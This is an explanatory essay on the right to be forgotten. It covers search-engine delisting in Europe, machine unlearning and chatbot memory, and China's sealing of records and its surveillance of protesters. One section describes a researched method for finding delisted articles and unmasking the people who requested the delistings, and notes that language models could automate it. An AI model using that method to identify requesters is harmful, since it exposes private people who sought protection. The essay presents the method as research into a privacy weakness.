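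People can still find an article after Google delists it. If Google delists an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, a search for "John Smith" will no longer return it, but a search for "trip to Paris" still can, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*. Anyone can also read the article on the newspaper's own site or find it with that site's search box.

### How Google decides

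A person fills in a web form that lists the pages and explains what is wrong with them. Software sorts the requests and settles some of the simple ones. Trained reviewers, some of them outside contractors, handle the others and pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. They work through four questions:

1. Does the request contain enough information to decide?
2. Does the person have a connection to a European country, such as residency or citizenship?
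3. Does the page appear in a search for the person's name, and does it contain the name?
4. Is the information inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive, and does the public still have an interest in finding it by name?

The last question requires the most judgment. A public role counts against delisting, but only for information connected to that role. Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* gives the example of an architect, whose buildings are open to relevant criticism but whose personal life may have nothing to do with the job. The age of the information matters because circumstances change. A report of an upcoming trial goes out of date if the trial ends without a conviction, and a story about a company's boss may lose its relevance once that person has left business.

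Google also leans towards delisting pages about acquittals and "spent" convictions, which the country's law treats as expired. When a state has closed a record, delisting makes copies outside the state's control harder to find too. But the seriousness of a crime can outweigh its age. Google refused to delist four articles about a Belgian who had received a seven-year sentence in 2006 for raping and sexually abusing a relative and two other minors. It did delist 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's invitation. Google explained that the person had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics.

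Under a 2022 EU court ruling, a person who requests delisting because a page is inaccurate has to show that a significant part of it is manifestly false, but does not have to win a case against the publisher first. Children get more protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises in *Search engine delisting* (2026) that data collected when someone was a child usually warrants delisting.

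Someone whose delisting request Google rejects can take the decision to the national data protection authority and then to court. This remedy depends heavily on the regulator's powers, as a Canadian case shows. Canada's privacy commissioner found in August 2025 that Google had broken the law by continuing to show certain articles in searches for one person's name. The commissioner cannot issue binding orders, so a year later he had to ask the Federal Court to enforce the finding, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026).

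### How far a delisting reaches

France's regulator, the CNIL, wanted Google to delist pages worldwide, and in 2016 it fined the company €100,000 for refusing. Google argued that one country should not decide what people elsewhere can find. An adviser to the EU court agreed, warning that less democratic governments might use such a precedent to censor the web, according to Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*.

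In 2019 the court ruled that Google must delist links on its versions for all EU countries and discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions, as SCL's *CJEU rules search engines do not have to carry out global de-referencing* (2019) reports. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting in particular cases. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

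Google removes the link from its European sites and uses location signals to block it on every version of its search engine for users in the requester's country. If a man in Britain has a page delisted, people in Britain will not find it by searching his name, but someone in New York still can. Delisting therefore helps a person whose job and reputation are local much more than someone applying to an American company, whose staff may search from California.

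### What people ask Google to hide

Google received about 1.73 million delisting requests between May 2014 and mid-February 2025, covering 6.8 million pages, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It delisted 51.3% of the pages it had finished reviewing. Since 2016, private individuals have made about 91% of the requests, and politicians and government officials fewer than 2%. The right has therefore not mainly helped powerful people hide their pasts, but a small group of requesters has used it heavily. By January 2018, the most active 1% accounted for about a fifth of all the pages requested.

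In 2024 Google received nearly 180,000 requests to delist over 800,000 pages, about 40% more pages than the year before, according to *Overshared online?* (2025), an analysis by Surfshark, which sells privacy software. Google delisted over 60% of the pages reviewed that year, and 99% of those in the category for personal details such as home addresses. Requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

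Microsoft gets far fewer requests for its search engine, Bing, than Google does, but publishes more recent figures. In the first half of 2026 it received requests covering 46,510 pages and accepted 45%, according to Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests*. The share was 56% for Britain and 22% for Germany. People in the two countries may ask about different kinds of page, so the gap does not prove that reviewers treat Germans more strictly.

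Delisting requests cover two different problems. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a 2019 study by Google researchers, analysed 3.2 million pages and found that 29% were on social media or directory sites that showed personal information. Another 21% were on news or government sites, and most of these concerned the requester's legal history. Hardly anyone would defend a stranger's right to find a private person's home address by name, but the press and public want to keep reports of court cases most of all.

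Four of the ten sites from which Google has delisted the most pages are Swedish people-search or court-record sites. Google delisted about three-quarters of the 77,213 MrKoll pages that people asked about, and 88% of the 19,250 from Krimfup, which sells access to criminal judgments. People had little chance of making these sites delete anything while publishing certificates shielded them, so delisting was the best they could get. But an employer who knew about Krimfup could still search the site directly.

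### Finding what Google hid

Delisting a page can help reveal who made the request. In 2016 the computer scientist Minhui Xue and four colleagues studied 283 British media pages that they knew Google had delisted. The most common subjects included violent crime, road accidents, drugs and financial misconduct. The team identified the requester for 80 of the pages.

They then showed how to find delisted pages that were not on any published list. An attacker collects news articles on subjects that people want hidden, extracts the names in them and searches for each name. If an article that should come up is missing, Google has probably delisted it, and the name searched points to the person who asked. The team used this method to find two delisted articles and the people who had requested the delistings.

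Two examples show only that the method works, and a search engine can omit a page for reasons other than delisting. The work was slow in 2016, but a language model could now extract the names and run the searches cheaply. When Google tells website owners that it has delisted a page, it no longer gives them any personal data about the requester. This does little to protect the requester if the article names only one person. Bing puts its notice about filtering at the bottom of every results page in the countries concerned, so the notice doesn't reveal whether any results were removed.

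### The press's objection

Journalists object that delisting lets a private company decide in secret which lawful, accurate articles the public can easily find. A newspaper can ask Google to review a delisting, but it often cannot argue its case well because it does not know who made the request or why. An article that does not appear in searches for a person's name is also much less useful to employers, voters and later reporters.

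Publishers have a stronger complaint when a court tells them to change the article itself. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* reported on a crash that killed two people and injured three, and gave the full name of the drunk driver who had caused it. The driver, a doctor, served his sentence, and in 2006 a court granted him rehabilitation, which formally restores a convicted person's standing. In 2008 the paper put its archive online, where anyone who searched for his name could find the article. The paper refused his request to remove his name. Belgian courts ordered it to replace his name with the letter X in the online version, and its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

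In July 2023, in *Hurbain v. Belgium*, the judges ruled against Hurbain by 12 votes to five. They accepted that news archives should normally stay intact, because historians and the public depend on them. A court may order a change only after weighing several factors, including the age of the story, its present interest, the person's public role and conduct since, the harm of keeping it accessible and the effect on the press. In this case, the driver named in the article was a private person, more than 15 years had passed, and the article had no historical importance. Researchers could still find his name in the printed edition.

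The dissenting judges were reasonably worried that a publisher who receives hundreds of these requests may find it easier to grant them all than to weigh each one, and may stop naming people altogether. But the harm to the record in *Le Soir*'s case was small. Readers can still learn that a drunk driver killed two people and how the paper covered it. They only lose the ability to find the article by searching for the driver's name.

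The Belgian remedy also has a practical advantage because it changes the article itself, not just one way of finding it. Any search tool that later reads the altered article will find an X, whatever the user typed.

### Searching without a name

Delisting protects people only from searchers who start with a name. A face search starts with a photograph and can return the news article itself if the article includes the person's picture. The searcher then has both the name and the story without having searched Google for the name.

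PimEyes lets people ask it to leave their faces out of its results. To honour a request, it must keep a measurement of the person's face so that it can recognise the face whenever someone uploads it. Clearview AI has resisted more openly. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it between 2022 and 2024 and told it to stop holding their residents' faces. In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that the country's regulator had authority over the company. The same month the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that it had ignored the European fines. Google has offices, advertisers and staff in Europe, which gives regulators leverage over it that they lack over Clearview.

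Many chatbots now search the web while they write an answer, and may try dozens of queries where a person would try one or two. If someone asks about John Smith, a chatbot might search for his employer, his town and his profession, and find the article on Paris through queries for which Google never had to block it. The chatbot can then link the story to his name in its answer.

A chatbot can also answer from its training data without searching the web. In August 2024 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. This was false, but the answer gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could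 search the web and no longer gave the answer, but noyb argued that the false story might remain in the model.

European law lets Holmen ask for this, since the right to erasure covers any company that processes personal data. Regulators have been less clear about how a company must respond. In December 2024 the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that an authority can even order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model. In February 2025 the CNIL took a softer line, accepting that cost or technical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request, and that filtering the model's output can be enough where retraining would be disproportionate.

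### Why a model cannot just drop a fact

A search engine keeps an index, in effect a very long list of which pages to show for which words, and deleting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A language model has no such list. Training software shows it an enormous amount of text and, after each passage, slightly adjusts billions of numbers called weights so that the model predicts the next words better. Each fact is spread over many weights, which also help with many other facts.

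*Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes erasure, which removes a stored file or database row, from unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of data on a trained model. If a company erases the article about Smith from its training collection, a model already trained on that article will behave as it did before.

The only sure way to remove an article from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers have proposed splitting the data evenly among, say, 20 models and combining their answers, so that a company can delete an article by retraining only one model, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But each model then learns from much less text, which makes this approach unattractive for large language models.

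Most unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted fact. This may hide the fact without removing it. In a test published in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined models trained this way with methods that also tried to preserve their other abilities. The models still retained about 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the team stored each weight less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

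Removal from a model is also hard to check. An inspector can confirm a delisting by searching for the name, but would have to question a model in thousands of ways to be fairly confident that a fact had been removed. The model may also have learned the fact from several sources, so removing one article may change nothing. And if the developer has released the weights, no order can remove the fact from copies people have already downloaded.

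The remaining option is to filter the chatbot's output. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names, among them "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. Some of the other names belonged to people who had complained about false answers, including an Australian mayor. Such a filter resembles delisting, because the information stays where it is and the company only stops people from reaching it through the name. It is much cruder, because Google removes one page from the results for "John Smith", while a filter stops the chatbot from naming anyone called John Smith.

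### What people want an assistant to forget

Many AI assistants now also save details from one conversation for use in later ones, usually as notes separate from the model's weights. These notes are technically much easier to delete than information in the weights, but it is hard to know which ones to delete.

Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that people forgive each other partly because both sides forget. When one side keeps everything, it can choose which episodes to bring up. They imagine a customer disputing a refused loan with a company that quotes old conversations the customer has no record of. The paper is theoretical and measures none of this.

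In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 American adults about things they regretted sharing with an AI assistant. Respondents described 179 occasions when they had wanted an assistant to forget something, which the team sorted into 15 categories. Some match the kinds of data that privacy law already treats as sensitive, but others, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, do not. The survey included only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so it cannot show how common that wish is.

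Existing controls work poorly in these cases. Users can open a temporary chat that the assistant will not remember, but they must choose it before they start, and many realise only afterwards that they have said too much. They can also delete a saved memory, if they know it exists. Xu and colleagues built Fence, a tool that lets people choose categories once and then keeps any conversation on those subjects out of memory, while still letting the assistant use it to answer the current question. Fifteen people who tried Fence alongside ordinary memory settings described it as easier to use and more trustworthy, though the test was small and run by the tool's designers.

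Fence differs from European delisting mainly in being a standing rule that applies before the assistant saves anything, so people don't have to request each removal. Under the Google ruling, they must find each damaging page, fill in a form and wait for a decision. Michigan put a similar burden on people petitioning for expungement, and few of those eligible ever got one. Applying the rule before anything is saved also avoids the problem of unlearning, as long as the company keeps the same conversations out of its training data.

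## China: sealed records in a state that can identify almost anyone

European delisting depends on regulators who can give orders to a company. In China the state itself holds the fullest records about people and can identify almost anyone, in the street or online. But since 1 January 2026, Chinese police have had to withhold records of minor offences from most employers, landlords and others who ask. The same police trace and detain people who join political protests, so China is a good place to see whether second chances can exist without protection for dissent.

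### Cameras, real names and blacklists

China has an estimated several hundred million surveillance cameras, including private ones. The police can also identify people without cameras, because much of daily life requires a verified identity. Passengers need an identity document to take a high-speed train, hotels report their guests to the police, and since December 2019 phone companies have had to scan the face of anyone registering a new number. Social media companies must verify their users' identities, usually through their phone numbers, so the police can identify people whose usernames hide them from other readers.

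China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many people abroad believe it does. The phrase "social credit system", which the government was already using in the 2000s, covers many separate schemes. Some cities have run points schemes for residents, mostly with small rewards, and the company behind the payment app Alipay has a commercial score of its own. Regulators keep lists of companies that break the rules, and the central bank runs a fairly ordinary register of loans and late payments.

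The Supreme People's Court's blacklist, which dates from 2013, is the scheme with the harshest effects on individuals. Courts put people on it for defying a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford to pay. Listed people cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and the public can look up their names.

Courts have also used the blacklist in disputes about speech. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the lawyer Li Xiaolin learned he was on it when he tried to fly home from a work trip. A court had ordered him to apologise in a defamation case and then judged his apology insincere.

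### Article 136

The Public Security Administration Punishments Law covers close to 200 minor offences, such as street brawls and petty theft, and allows up to 15 days' detention, according to The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Controversy Over Sealing Petty Offense Records* (2025). Chinese law does not treat these offences as crimes, and the police decide the punishment without a trial. They have recently handled about 8 million cases a year, so even a small effect on each person's chances of work would be large in total.

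The legislature revised the law on 27 June 2025. The new Article 136 requires police to seal records of public security violations and forbids them to give the records to any organisation or individual. China Policy's *Public opinion turned against the sealing of public security violation records* lists two exceptions. State bodies may consult the records when they need them to handle a case, and "relevant units" may do so when national regulations allow it. Anyone who consults the records must keep the contents confidential. Records are sealed without a petition, for adults as well as minors.

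Peng Xinlin, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, gave the main argument for sealing in China Daily's *Amended law requires records of minor offenses to be sealed* (2025). He said the records often lead to long-term social penalties that affect the education and jobs of offenders and their families. A few days' detention could therefore do far more harm than the law intended. Peng wanted strict limits on who could see the records, so that exceptions would not make sealing meaningless.

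Other experts shared this worry, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Legislature Proposes Sealing All Records of Minor Offenses* (2025). They thought the exceptions were too broad and noted that the draft did not require anyone to delete sealed records. The draft also clashed with another policy. After a 2021 change to the law on administrative penalties, many local governments had begun publishing their penalty decisions online, and sealing a police file does little for someone whose name is already on a government website.

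People convicted of crimes, even minor ones, did not get the same protection. Shortly before the new rule took effect, China Policy's *Is PRC legal reform ahead of public* described criminal records as permanent and unsealed. The criminal law requires most people with a conviction to disclose it when they apply for a job. Drunk driving can be a crime in China but drug use is not, so a drunk driver may have to tell every future employer about the conviction, while a drug user's record is sealed. In 2024 the Communist Party called for a system to seal records of minor crimes as well.

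### The dispute over drug users

The public hardly noticed Article 136 until late November 2025, when a drug rehabilitation centre's account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, pointed out that it covered drug offences. Another official account hinted in the comments that the rule was meant to shield rich and powerful drug users. NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) describes the uproar that followed. Social media users accused two law professors who had supported sealing, Zhao Hong and Lao Dongyan, of pushing a private agenda into law. A hashtag about Zhao briefly trended on the social network Weibo before censors removed it.

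NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, dismisses the accusation against the professors as a conspiracy theory. It accepts a milder complaint, that the legislature never consulted the public on the first draft to contain the article in its final form, though the legislature's rules did not require it to.

Opponents also had a reasonable worry about safety, since sealing makes it harder for a parent to find out whether a school bus driver has used drugs. A commission of the legislature answered that sealing restricts access to records without erasing them, and that authorised inquiries can continue, according to City News Service's *China clarifies sealing of minor offense records under revised law*. Caixin Global's *China's New Law on Minor Offense Records Sparks Debate on Second Chances* (2025) also reports that the official number of drug users fell by nearly 70% between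 2015 and 2024.

For years the police have kept a register of known drug users and matched it against hotel check-ins. Some former users have described officers coming to their room to demand a urine test. Article 136 hides the offence from a hotel that might hire such a person as a cleaner, but it does not stop the police from visiting when the same person books a room there.

Lao Dongyan's experience shows the limits of this kind of reform. In 2020 she objected when her housing estate wanted residents to enter by face scan, and the managers agreed to let people use a phone or card instead. She could also support a reform that the legislature already favoured. But when she criticised the state's own power to identify people in 2024, objecting to a government plan for a national online identity, Weibo censored her by suspending her account.

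China's legislature has no competitive elections to show it what people want, and NPC Observer argues that the dispute shows what happens when official consultations do not work either: public opinion comes out in more disruptive ways. The government can seal records without a free debate, but it then has to defend the policy to people who suspect it was written to benefit someone else.

### Credit repair

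Debtors can leave the blacklists through a procedure called credit repair. The national rules give people and companies a right to it unless a law or a central policy rules it out (重庆市渝中区发展和改革委员会, *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知*, 2026, a notice from a district government in Chongqing that reproduces the rules). They must first correct what they did wrong and meet their obligations. The authorities then stop publishing, sharing and using the bad record, and lift the penalties attached to it.

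*信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), explains that credit repair changes a record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired" but never deletes the history. The commentary reports that courts added 2.34 million listings to their blacklist in 2025 and ended 2.67 million through repair. It credits the Supreme People's Court with separating debtors who refuse to pay from those who cannot, whom it calls "honest but unfortunate".

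The figures count listings, so one person can appear more than once. They do not record whether people found work, borrowed again or fell back into debt after removal. Removal should at least restore the right to fly and take fast trains, which matters to anyone who travels for work. But studies of American sealing laws found little effect on jobs even after records were sealed, so the number of removals is a poor measure of second chances.

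Repair also works better for debts than for speech. Someone who owes 50,000 yuan knows what it takes to get off the list, but Li Xiaolin had to convince a judge that he was sorry for something he had said. To correct the wrong, a critic may have to take back the criticism.

### The central bank's relief for small debts

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, normally keeps a late payment on a person's credit report for five years after they have paid what they owe. In December 2025 it announced a single exception. Its published answers to common questions, from the People's Bank of China, set four conditions:

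- The late payment appears in the bank's own credit reporting system and belongs to an individual.
- It dates from between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025.
- The single overdue amount is no more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,420).
- The person paid it in full by 31 March 2026.

Borrowers did not have to apply for the exception. Suppose a woman missed a 3,000-yuan card payment in 2022 and paid it in January 2026. Under the usual rule, lenders would have seen the missed payment until January 2031. Under the exception, her report showed a normal repayment history and an overdue amount of zero by the end of February 2026. A man who was 10,500 yuan overdue on one loan got no relief, even if he paid on the same day.

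The central bank did not say how many people would benefit from the credit reset (Du, 2025, *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults*), though the credit system holds loan records for 810 million people. The central bank's Beijing branch had cleared more than a million bad records by April 2026 (GMT8 Press, 2026). One person may have several such records, so the number of people is probably lower.

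*China's central bank unveils one-off credit repair policy* (Zhou, 2025) reported that officials wanted to revive consumer spending and insisted they were not relaxing credit discipline. The policy's design supports that claim, because it covered only people who had repaid, who are probably safer borrowers than people who still owe, and its deadline gave everyone else a reason to pay. Chile, by contrast, hid small defaults in 2012 whether or not people had paid, and lenders then charged other borrowers more. It is unclear whether Chinese lenders have raised prices for people with clean records.

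Fraudsters soon offered to delete ineligible records for a fee. All genuine repair is free, and rules in force since April 2026 forbid anyone to charge for it, according to another Economic Daily commentary, *号称“征信洗白”是骗局* (2026).

### What the police bought after unrest

People who protest have no comparable way to repair their standing with the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) has the best measurement of how surveillance affects them. It matches 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for face recognition. The reports come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news stories around the world. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

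The study then compared 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

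Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not otherwise lead police to buy software. They predicted unrest from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, then used only this predicted unrest to estimate the effect on purchases. The estimated effect was larger, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

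It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore tested whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of face recognition. Each additional standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by about half where the police had also bought cameras to go with the software. Cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities.

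The evidence for this second result is weaker than for the first. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis, but passes it when the economists adjust for population. It measures the number of events, not how many people attended, and only a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censors may also have kept some unrest out of the news, though the pattern was similar for all three types of event, which differ in how sensitive they are.

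The contracts show what the police bought, not how they used it. The main analysis also leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which signed almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where the state watches the mostly Muslim Uyghur population especially closely. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on this technology, but they do show that the purchases helped the companies that sold it. Two years after their first security contract in a restive area, these companies had produced about 49% more software, some of it for shops and other commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting.

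### How police found the blank-paper protesters

The study's data end two years before the most widespread political protests in China for decades. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had trapped the victims. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper.

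The New York Times reported how police found a man who had protested in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way home. They phoned him the next day because his phone had been near the protest. He did not tell them where he lived, but about 20 minutes later officers knocked on his door. His disguise may have hidden him from the cameras, but his phone number was registered in his name. Federal agents in Maine likewise needed only a licence plate to reach Carlyn Williams.

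The police questioned and released many people, and held others for months. Cao Zhixin, a 26-year-old editor at a university press, had gone to a riverside vigil in Beijing with friends. After police began arresting her friends, she recorded a video asking the public not to let them disappear quietly. Police detained her in December and released her on bail the following April. By then the government had dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests may have hastened that decision, though the virus was already spreading too fast to contain.

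Identification has not ended protest. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 937 acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. Workers and homeowners led most of them, usually over unpaid wages or unfinished flats. These counts draw on social media and include very small gatherings, so they do not contradict Beraja and colleagues, who asked whether unrest would have been more common without the software. The authorities often tolerate a crowd that wants its wages, and are much quicker to punish people who criticise the Party.

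The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on people than on machines. Local police, neighbourhood officials and many informants watch those the state distrusts. If he is right, taking face recognition away from the police would help protesters less than one would expect from the purchasing data.

### The government's case and the 2025 rules

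Chinese officials defend surveillance and blacklists as protection for ordinary people against criminals and cheats. Police said that in 2021 they used DNA tests and face comparison to help find more than 10,000 people who had gone missing or been abducted as children, some of them decades earlier. A creditor who wins in court but still cannot get paid has good reason to support the blacklist. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people by the political scientist Genia Kostka, around 80% approved of social credit schemes. Some respondents may not have felt free to say otherwise, but many Chinese people have lost money to fraud and want it stopped.

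The government also limits what companies may do with faces. Rules in force since 1 June 2025 allow face recognition only for a specific purpose, when it is really necessary, and usually with the person's separate consent. A company may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Nobody may install the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Companies that store the faces of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

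The rules allow face recognition equipment in public places if it is necessary for public security and a sign is posted. The police would cite public security as the reason for nearly all of their cameras. The rules would have helped Lao Dongyan at the gate of her housing estate, but not the man in the balaclava.

Officials have occasionally been punished for misusing such systems. In June 2022 savers were travelling to Zhengzhou, in Henan province, to protest over frozen bank deposits when their Covid health codes turned red, which barred them from public transport and buildings. Officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors. After a national outcry, the city disciplined five officials. The savers had not criticised the Party, and the outcry came before censors could have hidden the incident.

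### What sealing protects when the police can still look

Article 136 makes no exception for political offences. Police often detain critics for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence in both this law and the criminal code. Someone detained for ten days under this law should therefore have their record sealed like anyone else's, and a private company that asks the police about them should learn nothing. Because employers in China are wary of political trouble, this could save the person's career.

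The protection is weakest where the state is the employer. Applicants for many government jobs go through political vetting, and the exception for inquiries under national regulations can allow this. The article also doesn't let people see who has looked at their file, whereas Norwegians can see who has looked at their tax records. If an officer privately tells a manager about a detention, the person detained may never find out, and any complaint would have to go to the police themselves.

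A government can have forgetting rules without protecting dissent. The Chinese state gives up very little by sealing records, because it keeps the information and gains workers who can find jobs and borrowers who can spend. To protect dissent, it would have to give up a power it uses. The Chinese rules mostly restrain other people from acting on what the state knows, and they leave the police free to identify a person, link them to a record, judge them by it and act on that judgment.

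Sealing can even make it harder to hold the police to account. Published penalty decisions embarrass the people they name, but they let journalists and lawyers see how often the police punish a joke or a complaint. If the police hide those decisions along with the names, the public loses one of its few ways to count such cases. China could avoid this by publishing the decisions without names, just as Michigan removed names from the expunged records it gave researchers.
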